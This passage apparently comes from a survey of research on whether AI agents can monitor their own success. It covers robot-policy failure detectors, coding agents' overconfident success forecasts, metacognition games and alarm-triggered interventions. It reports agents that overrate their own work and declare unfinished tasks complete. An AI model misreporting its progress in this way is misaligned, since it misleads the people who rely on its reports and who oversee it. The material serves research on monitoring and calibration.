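Another approach is to give the detector examples of some new conditions in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the unchanged VLA again, and uses these runs to train SAFE's detector and set its threshold.

The reported F1 score, averaged over a wide range of accepted false-alarm rates, improved in all four settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm.

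| Setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The second column gives the F1 score of a useless detector that raises the alarm on every run. That score is high when most runs fail, and with π₀ on the real robot it is well above the scores of both SAFE and SAFECAST. SAFECAST is more reliable than SAFE under changed conditions, but its margin over this trivial rule is sometimes small or negative. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike the rehearsed ones.

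### Information present and information used

In two of SAFE's examples, the robot misses its grasp and then makes the placing movement with an empty gripper. The detector raises the alarm, so the VLA's features contain evidence of the failure, but the VLA continues as if it held the object. Gemini CLI made a similar error when it moved files to a folder that did not exist.

A system can contain information that it does not use. The VLA's features come from camera images, and a dropped pot is visible in those images, so almost any detailed summary of the scene will contain evidence of the accident, whether or not the VLA uses it to choose its movements. SAFE's network learned to detect that evidence by training on human-supplied labels. Its success shows that the features contain the evidence, but not that the VLA represents the event as its own failure.

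Some behaviour suggests that VLAs use part of this information. *SAFE* describes policies that miss an object and reach for it again, sometimes until time runs out. But such a policy may be reacting only to the current image, which shows an empty gripper and the object on the table. It would then treat the tenth attempt just like the first, with no sign that its actions have stopped working.

To help settle the question, researchers could train an identical detector on the features of a separate vision network that sees the same images but controls nothing. If it performed as well as SAFE, the signal would reflect what is visible in the scene rather than anything specific to the policy. Park and colleagues made a related comparison with a general vision-language model that watched the video for failures. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for their own detector. However,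 their detector had trained on labelled failures while the vision-language model was only prompted, and a whole run counted as a failure if a single frame was judged to be one.

In the second experiment, researchers would directly shift the features towards the failure zone during a normal run. If the arm paused or tried again, the policy would be using the information in those features. If the arm only moved erratically, the zone might be a by-product of bad movements.

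Whether the added detector counts as self-monitoring depends on what we include in the agent. A robot that contains both the VLA and the detector, and stops when the alarm sounds, meets Ji and colleagues' test for metacognitive monitoring, but a VLA whose score is only logged for a researcher does not.

The origin of the detector matters less than whether its output can change what the agent does next. The detector is a separate part, built and trained by someone else, but the comparators that scientists propose in the brain are also distinct from the circuits that issue movements, and the lander's designers wrote its estimates of control by hand. In Podolinsky and colleagues' system, the alarm, together with a prediction of the failure type, triggers a correction to the VLA's behaviour. They report that this can raise the success rate on a real robot.

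## Coding agents asked to predict their own success

SAFE needed a separate network, trained on labelled runs, to find signs of failure in a robot policy. A coding agent runs on a language model, so anyone can ask it how likely it is to succeed. Asking takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internal features, but the answer helps only if it differs between runs that succeed and runs that fail.

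*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. The average task requires changes to 107 lines in about four files, and the finished change, called a patch, succeeds if it passes the tests.

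### A second agent as the judge

The agent that does the work never gives an estimate. Kaddour and colleagues start a second agent on the same model and ask it for the probability that the first one succeeds. This judge can read files and search the code, but it cannot run or change anything. The rest of its information depends on when it makes the estimate:

- Before the work, it has the task description and the original code.
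- During the work, it has the record of the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it has the task description and the code with the patch applied.

Using one model for both roles keeps ability constant, so differences between the stages should come mainly from the information available. But the design does not test what the working agent itself could report. The judge reviewing a patch does not see the run that produced it, so it cannot tell whether the patch came from a clear diagnosis or from repeated guessing. The working agent has that history in its context and can usually run tests, while the judge has to decide by reading.

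The estimates also go to the researchers rather than back to the working agent, so this is not yet metacognitive monitoring by Ji and colleagues' definition.

### Predicted and actual success

All three models expected far more success than they achieved.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
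| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The judges mostly erred by overestimating the probability of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of their estimates for failed runs were at least 70%, but only 11% of their estimates for successful runs were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before starting work were so close to 100% that they could barely be used to rank the tasks.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about both their own patches and each other's, so favouritism towards a model's own patches does not explain the overconfidence. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

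Asking several models would not have helped much either. In 87% of cases, the three models' estimates of the chance of success before the work were all above 50% or all below it, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Like the robot car's networks and the Go programs, the models agreed because they made the same mistake.

Claude Opus 4.5 is better calibrated when it judges a single answer than when it judges a patch. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE (the average gap between stated confidence and success rate) of 0.14 for its answers to individual questions, compared with 0.37 for its patches. Difficulty explains part of the difference, since the model answered about 75% of the questions correctly and high confidence was usually justified. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had an ECE of 0.07 on the same questions, close to the one human tester's 0.05.

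### Doubt that does not separate success from failure

The estimates made during the work are the most relevant to loss of control. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. But it fell by nearly the same amount in successful and failed runs, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within about 5 points of each other throughout. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet".

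| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Halting a random half of Claude's 100 runs would stop about 13 or 14 of the 27 that were going to succeed. Choosing which half to halt using Claude's estimates at the 75% mark, which had an AUROC of 0.52, would do hardly any better.

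Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), the reverse of what a useful signal would show, though the relationship was weak and just reached statistical significance. Gemini's estimates became more informative between the first checkpoint and the second. This is the most encouraging result in the table, but it rests on only 22 successes. With so few successes, an AUROC of 0.64 has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.78, by a standard approximation. The intervals that Kaddour and colleagues calculated for the estimates made before and after the work are just as wide. They show that the signals are not strong, but not that any of the signals is worthless.

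GPT's results also show that a drop in confidence can look like better self-knowledge. Between the first checkpoint and the last, its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. GPT had become less confident about every run, which brought its average estimate closer to the true success rate but didn't help it distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

The estimates made during a run may have been low because the record of an unfinished run contains errors, dead ends and missing pieces even when the run will succeed. The judge's instructions also told it to look for signs of confusion. Claude's estimates fit this explanation. They averaged 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% for the finished patch, when the judge no longer saw the dead ends.

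### Why a plausible patch reassures the judge

All three models were slightly worse at separating success from failure when they judged a patch than when they had only the task description, even though the patch gave them more information. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is significant on its own, and because the three models worked on the same tasks, their agreement is suggestive at most.

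Kaddour and colleagues think that the patch anchors the judge, which then assesses whether the code looks reasonable and neglects how hard the task was. In their example, the task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The setting came from Chromium, the software underlying the browser's display component. Before the work, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as having to get Chromium's exact name for the setting right without being able to look it up. After the work, it reviewed code that handled the browser's versions sensibly and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

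Only running the code or finding the Chromium documentation could have removed the risk that the first judge had identified, because a guessed name looks as convincing in a patch as the right one. The second judge treated the presence of an answer as evidence that it was correct, much as Gemini CLI treated having issued a command as evidence that the folder existed.

Even if early estimates were reliably better than later ones, that would not show that agents can detect when they are losing control, because an estimate made before the first step cannot be based on anything that goes wrong afterwards.

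### Asking for bugs

The researchers also told some judges to search for faults in the patch before estimating its chance of success. Average estimates fell to about 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, still well above the true success rates. The share of failed patches given an estimate of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. The extra search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

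Looking for bugs improved the prediction for one failed patch to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added a missing identifier to the list of data that the program fetches. The ordinary judge gave it an 85% chance of success. The judge that looked for bugs gave it 25%, after following the data further and finding that a later function would leave the identifier out of the result.

The judge may have given lower estimates because it found real faults, or because its instructions to be critical led it to mark every patch down. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working patches and for faulty ones.

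| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for faulty patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT marked everything down equally. A simple rescaling of its ordinary estimates corrects the same error more cheaply. Platt scaling, the method the researchers used, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past estimates and their outcomes:

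new estimate = L(*a* × log-odds of the old estimate + *b*)

Here L is the logistic function from the robot car's risk formula. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.6, for example, 90% becomes 64%, 73% becomes 35% and 50% becomes 17%. The estimates stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

Rescaling cut GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting 35% every time would give an ECE of 0, but it does show that good calibration was possible without inspecting the patches.

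The search may have added information for Gemini and Claude, because their estimates fell further for faulty patches than for correct ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this needs a larger test.

### When the working agent makes the estimate

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether agents could predict their own success while working on a task. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. After every tool call, such as a command or a piece of Python code, the agent had to estimate its chance of fixing the problem within its limit of 70 calls.

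For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less so as it worked. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, whereas Kaddour's Claude judge became less confident.

Several differences could explain this. Barkan's agents assessed their own work, while Kaddour's judges read someone else's and were told to look for trouble. The models and tasks also differed. After an agent finished, Barkan and colleagues kept its last estimate in the average for every later step, so confident agents that finished early still counted in the later averages.

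The two experiments agree better on discrimination. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the first steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly in runs that would succeed, which separated these from runs that would fail, but it also rose slowly in the failing runs until the gap had shrunk. Kaddour's Claude judge also did better at the first checkpoint than at the later ones. Most of Barkan's OpenAI models instead became better at telling success from failure as they worked, so late deterioration is not common to all language models. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

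*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, on long information-seeking tasks, established measures of uncertainty clearly separated failed runs from successful ones only near the end. Trying again after a run had finished worked better than intervening during it. A model's internal representations may provide better signals, as they did in the robot arms. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success on coding tasks more accurately from the internal representations of small language models than from the probabilities the models assigned to their words.

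### Results from newer models

Most of the models in these experiments have since been replaced by models that complete far more of the same kind of work. Later evidence suggests that the newer models are less overconfident in some settings, partly because they succeed more often, but their estimates are still of little use for predicting which runs will fail.

In a preliminary study in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild a program from scratch, given only the finished program and its documentation, and then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the actual score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their self-assigned scores had little correlation with the test results. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed less than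 half of the tests.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave 86 to two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. Its self-ratings may have hardly changed from Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and overrated itself by 20 points, so its typical self-rating was about 85. Opus 5 scored about 97%, and 10 points or more below that is in the mid-80s. If a model's self-ratings stay about the same while its work improves, it goes from overconfident to underconfident. The comparison is loose because the researchers also changed the wording and timing of the question between the two models.

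Both of the newer models overestimated their scores on a hard task, rebuilding the programming language PHP. Each recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed a score of about 70. The real scores were 7 and 14.5.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, a large model with public weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task involving secure connections to a server, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The predictions were apparently based on how manageable the task looked and didn't account for the ability of the model attempting it.

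*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also improved the calibration of success estimates without improving how well they ranked runs. It had a different model judge about 600 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 72% of which succeeded. Plain estimates had an ECE of 0.19 for both agents and an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-5.5 and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.7. A more structured method cut the ECE to 0.05 and 0.11, respectively, but the AUROC fell to 0.61 and 0.54.

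The most recent models also often submit unfinished work. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a set of robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always ended by declaring the task complete, but only 27% and 16% of those submissions, respectively, were correct. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than a stated probability, since an agent with nothing to lose might submit work it doubts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that training made a small model's forecasts more informative.

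### Decisions with a price

An agent's stated probability of success may also have little to do with what it would choose. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The models saw the result of each accepted contract before considering the next.

If the probability of success is *p*, the expected profit from accepting a contract is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 dollars. For example, an estimated 75% chance of success gives an expected profit of 50 cents. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete only half of them. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would have accepted only the half it could complete, earning an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

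The models' choices were sensible given their estimates. For each model, a cut-off on the stated probability of success, allowed to vary with the money earned so far, predicted nearly all its decisions. The models lost money because their estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and made a profit, although its AUROC did not improve and its stated estimates fell only a little. Its estimates had ranked the tasks somewhat informatively from the start, and with experience it began to require a higher estimate before accepting a contract.

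This is good evidence that stated confidence and choice are correlated, but each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have based the decision on the number it had just written.

### Tests that never ask for a number

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem with two games in which models have to use their confidence without stating it. The games resemble tests in which animals can decline a difficult question.

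In the Delegate Game, which Ackerman presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. The model and the teammate first answer 50 questions each, with feedback that shows how good the teammate is. If both are right half the time and the model delegates at random, the team scores 50%. A model that knew exactly which questions it would get wrong could delegate only those and raise the team's score to 75%.

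Ackerman tested 17 models in a game where they could delegate scientific and factual questions that they had already answered once outside the game. Ackerman measured the partial correlation between delegating a question and having answered it wrongly before, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. A value of 1 would mean that models delegated exactly the questions they had previously got wrong. The highest value was 0.3. When Ackerman replaced earlier correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, a measure of its uncertainty, the highest value was nearly 0.5. Models therefore made some use of an internal signal of uncertainty, and newer ones tended to use it more, but the signal was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

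Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the decision to delegate as much as the internal signal did, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models, most notably OpenAI's, delegated little even to a perfect teammate. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its team's score above the better player's, by 5 to 9 points on two sets of questions.

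GPT-5 did poorly in this game, possibly because it was reluctant to delegate. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which GPT-5 described its own decision-making about as well as people describe theirs, while the older GPT-4o could not. A model may be able to describe how it makes decisions and still use that knowledge badly when it has to choose.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The model sees a question from the earlier round and is told, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It has to give a different answer without seeing the old one, so it must work out what it would have said. Since answers can change by chance, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its old answer had been "lost in transmission".

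Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong. Some may have used a shortcut, such as picking an unlikely option or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both sets of multiple-choice questions, a pattern that these shortcuts could not explain. Even the best performers changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. They were also more likely to repeat an answer when they had been sure of it the first time, even though those answers should have been the easiest to predict.

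## Agents that use uncertainty to stop, check or ask for help

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, language models could pass a question to a teammate, but they were poor at identifying the questions they would get wrong. A designer can instead give the agent a rule that makes it ask for help when it is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied such a rule to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The robot should ask which one the user means, because the wrong choice could damage the microwave or start a fire.

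### Asking when several plans remain plausible

The system, called KnowNo, works in three steps:

1. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each one a probability.
2. KnowNo discards every option whose probability falls below a threshold.
3. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which was also used to set the alarms on the robot arms. Suppose the designer has 19 past situations in which someone marked the right option, and will accept an error rate of 10%. The threshold is then the second-lowest probability that the model gave to a right option. Suppose that is 0.15. If the model now gives the metal bowl 0.40 and the plastic bowl 0.45, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.92, no other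 option could reach the threshold, and the robot would act without asking.

In new situations of the same kind, the right option passes KnowNo's threshold at least 90% of the time on average, so the robot carries out a wrong option without asking in at most 10% of cases. The robot arms' thresholds, by contrast, limited false alarms but not missed failures. KnowNo's threshold doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. If a model gave all its options the same probability, the robot would ask every time.

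KnowNo measures uncertainty about which action to take. Once the user has chosen the plastic bowl, the list of options doesn't show whether the robot is about to drop it. To decide whether to carry on halfway through a task, an agent needs to predict whether the whole run will succeed.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

Hathidara trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast its own success in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). At each step, the agent wrote its next action and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the run would eventually succeed. Hathidara chose eventual success as the target because a long task can have many good routes, which makes it hard to say whether a single step is right.

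The main reward for confidence is based on the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The agent controls only *c*, which appears only in the last term. That term is a penalty that is zero when *c* equals *p*, so the agent scores highest by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

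Some sensible-looking alternatives are not proper. One rewards the agent with 1 minus the absolute gap between its confidence and the outcome. The table compares the two rules for a run with a 30% chance of success.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier reward | Average reward with the absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

With the absolute gap, the agent does best by claiming a 0% chance. If its true chance were 70%, it would do best by claiming 100%.

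In practice, the choice of rule made little difference to how well the forecasts ranked steps. In WebShop, six rewards, including the absolute gap, produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, differences too small to distinguish the rewards. Training with no reward for confidence produced 0.56. However, AUROC does not show whether a rule has made the forecasts exaggerated.

### Better forecasts, with help from the clock

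Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs, labelling every step with the final result of its run. On new recordings, the model's forecasts ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones more often than they had before training.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with both factors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
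| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent's forecasts in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Failing runs tend to last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. The SAFE researchers had to remove the same clue from their robot data. After Hathidara statistically controlled for both factors, the trained forecasts were still informative, while the untrained ones were close to chance (0.48 to 0.53), so training taught the agent something beyond step number and output length. The WebShop result is the least certain because it rests on only about 20 successes.

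Training also made the entropy of the agent's words a worse predictor of success. Before training, entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three environments. After training, these fell to 0.66, 0.40 and 0.43. Average entropy in ALFWorld dropped to about a sixth of its former value, so the agent had become sure of nearly every word it wrote. In TextWorld and WebShop, the trained agent tended to be surer of its words in runs that failed, so an alarm that treated low entropy as a sign of success would have misled its users.

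In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live runs in ALFWorld, attempting each task six times. Four versions of the reward cut its ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lower forecasts of success, which fell from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of runs succeeded, but they were so much shorter than failed runs that they contained only 5.7% of the steps. A constant forecast of 5.7% would therefore have brought the ECE close to zero.

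An extra incentive can also distort an honest forecast. One version of the reward added a bonus of 0.4 × *c*(1 − *c*) to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. With that bonus, a forecast of about 18% maximizes the expected reward when the true chance is 5.7%, and the agent's forecasts averaged 16%.

There was also some real improvement. Over the first three steps of a run, when the step number provides almost no information, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent that learned only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent did not get better or worse at the tasks. A model twice the size had a smaller gain in AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance.

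### Doomed tasks and failing attempts

To detect a loss of control, an agent has to recognise when an attempt is failing, as well as when a task is hard. Hathidara tested this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which held difficulty constant. Over the first three steps, the AUROC for distinguishing failed from successful attempts was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. The test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training.

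The agent did learn to recognise difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before the environment had responded to any of its actions, AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Before training, the agent gave its confidence at that step as 50% every time in a check on 64 tasks.

The training method helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step in them gets the same label, and the reward pushes the agent's forecasts for that task down from the start. The agent can learn what a failing attempt looks like only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

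TextWorld was a partial exception. On the tasks that allowed a comparison before and after live training, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. But the trained agent averaged only 0.51 over all suitable tasks, and the control agent that learned only the format scored 0.52. Hathidara does not claim that the reward for honest forecasts caused the gain.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also tests whether an agent can tell a bad run from a hard task, by measuring how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when the model and the task stay the same. It cites FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that abandons unpromising runs and starts again. This reduced the text that the model had to process and write by 15–20%, but it wrongly flagged 5% of good runs. The system's training includes pairs of successful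 and failed runs at the same task, which should help it learn about individual runs as well as tasks.

The cause of a failure determines which response can help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that, for coding agents, a high AUROC can come from differences in task difficulty or model ability, which don't show that an alarm will lead to a repair. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, but one always solves the same half of its tasks while the other has an even chance on every task. Retrying every failure once would leave the first agent at 50% and raise the second to 75%. When the first agent fails, it needs to stop or pass the task to a more capable model.

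The paper therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. It also recommends giving each method the same number of attempts when comparing them, since an agent that retries after an alarm has extra chances to succeed even if the alarm is worthless.

### Using the forecast to choose a strategy

An agent can also use a forecast of success to choose its actions, without waiting for an alarm. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) added a success predictor to an agent with a world model. The predictor's five outputs estimate whether the agent will finish within one fifth of the time limit, two fifths, and so on up to the full limit. At each step, the agent adjusts the latent state in its world model in the direction that most increases the predicted chance of success, then takes the action its policy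 would choose for the adjusted state.

Valiente and Pilly also built a version around a language model. They report that their agents solved unfamiliar tasks more effectively than standard agents did in simulated robot manipulation and in ALFWorld. They reason that an ordinary agent may get stuck in a new situation because it receives no reward for a long time, while a forecast of success gives an agent something to improve immediately.

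An agent that chooses actions to maximise its own forecast can no longer use that forecast as an independent check, because it will favour options that it overrates. A Go program that chooses the move with the highest estimate has the same problem.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a fairly good alarm can make an agent worse if responding to it disrupts runs that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and an alarm catches 70% of failures but wrongly flags 30% of successes. It goes off in 14 of the 20 failing runs and 24 of the 80 successful ones, so only 14 of its 38 alarms (37%) flag real failures.

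Now suppose that each intervention raises the chance of success by *g* on a failing run and lowers it by *h* on a good one. Over the 100 runs, intervening gains 14*g* successes and loses 24*h*. It pays only if *g* is more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times *h*. In general, the gain divided by the harm must exceed

(success rate × false-alarm rate) / (failure rate × detection rate)

The same alarm therefore becomes harder to use as the agent improves.

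| Agent's success rate | Share of alarms that are right | Gain must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.11 × harm |
| 50% | 70% | 0.43 × harm |
| 80% | 37% | 1.7 × harm |
| 95% | 11% | 8.1 × harm |

A designer who upgrades the underlying model should test the alarm again, even if the alarm still separates failures from successes as well as before.

A stricter threshold can help. Suppose that, for the agent with an 80% success rate, a stricter alarm catches only 40% of failures but flags just 10% of successes. In 100 runs, it would raise 8 correct alarms and 8 false ones. If an intervention raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points on a failing run and lowers it by 15 on a good one, the original alarm adds 0.6 successes per 100 runs and the stricter one adds 1.2. If the intervention lowers the chance of success on a good run by only 10 points, the original alarm is slightly better,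 adding 1.8 successes against 1.6. The best threshold therefore depends on the effects of the intervention as well as on the alarm's accuracy.

A perfect alarm would never interrupt a good run, but the gain would still depend on how many failing runs the intervention rescues. If 20% of runs fail and the intervention rescues 30% of those, the success rate rises by 6 percentage points. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect prediction would have gained at most 4 to 8 points in its experiments, because interrupting an agent partway through also does harm. Making the monitoring model more than 20 times larger did not improve its predictions. Where interruptions do more harm than good, the paper recommends letting the runs finish and choosing among the results.

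### Where an intervention helps

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the gain and the harm directly. They recorded 1,864 runs by two models with public weights, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The researchers then returned to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. They tried four kinds of message:

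- the agent's own reflection on its progress;
- feedback from a critic that had checked the work in a copy of the environment;
- a next action chosen by a stronger model;
- advice based on a list of mistakes that the agent had made on other tasks.

In AppWorld, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. These figures are from completed runs, so they do not show how early a warning would have come. Inserting any of four kinds of message at a random step of a successful run lowered the success rate, by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

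Qwen completed about 66% of its AppWorld tasks. With an alarm that catches 70% of failures and flags 30% of successes, the formula gives a net benefit only if the gain exceeds 0.81 times the harm. The most harmful kind of message would therefore have to raise the success rate on the failing runs it reached by more than 26 percentage points to produce a net benefit.

Uncertainty poorly predicted when a message would help most. The measures that best identified failed runs were different from those that best identified where to step in. One measure is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own output is true. It was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma and slightly worse than chance for Qwen, yet it was the most consistent predictor of where a message would help. Its ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the measured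 gains, where 1 is perfect.

Messages helped most in the middle of a run, but when the researchers had each step judged in hindsight, the first error in a recoverable run was in the last third. A designer who can locate errors precisely therefore still has to find out when a correction works.

Li and colleagues used the alternative endings to train a program that predicts how much a message would change the final score, based on the uncertainty measures and the step number. The program intervenes only when the predicted gain reaches a threshold. They set this threshold to cap the share of successful training runs the program would disturb, at a level between 5% and 30%.

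The program raised scores in all 12 combinations of environment, model and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. The gains ranged from 1 point for Qwen in AppWorld to 26 points for Qwen in ALFWorld, so the ceiling of 4 to 8 points does not apply to every agent and task. In half of the combinations, including the one with the largest gain, the program waited until the run had ended and then returned to an earlier step, which is possible only if the agent's actions can be undone.

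When an agent often fails, intervening in every run can work nearly as well as intervening selectively. In ALFWorld, where Qwen failed almost half the time, sending a message in every run raised its success rate from 52.5% to 69.0%, and the selective program raised it to 71.1%. Selectivity mattered more in AppWorld, where a message in every run cut Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points from 65.5%, while the selective program raised it to 66.6% when the program had to act during the run.

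Predicting the gain worked better than predicting failure. When the researchers trained the same program to recognise failed AppWorld runs, Gemma's success rate after returning to an earlier step was 69.3%, hardly better than the 69.0% with no intervention. When they trained it on measured gains instead, the rate was 73.4%. The difference was much smaller when the program acted during the run, with success rates of 72.5% after training on failures and 73.6% after training on gains.

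Some of the improvement may come just from running part of a task again. After the researchers subtracted that effect, their program was still the best method in 10 of the 12 combinations. The larger obstacle is that someone has to rerun the agent from each step, in an environment that can be reset, for every new kind of agent and task. Asking the model for its confidence takes less work but is much less useful. Gemma's stated confidence was 100% at 86% of its steps.

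### Choosing between looking, asking and acting

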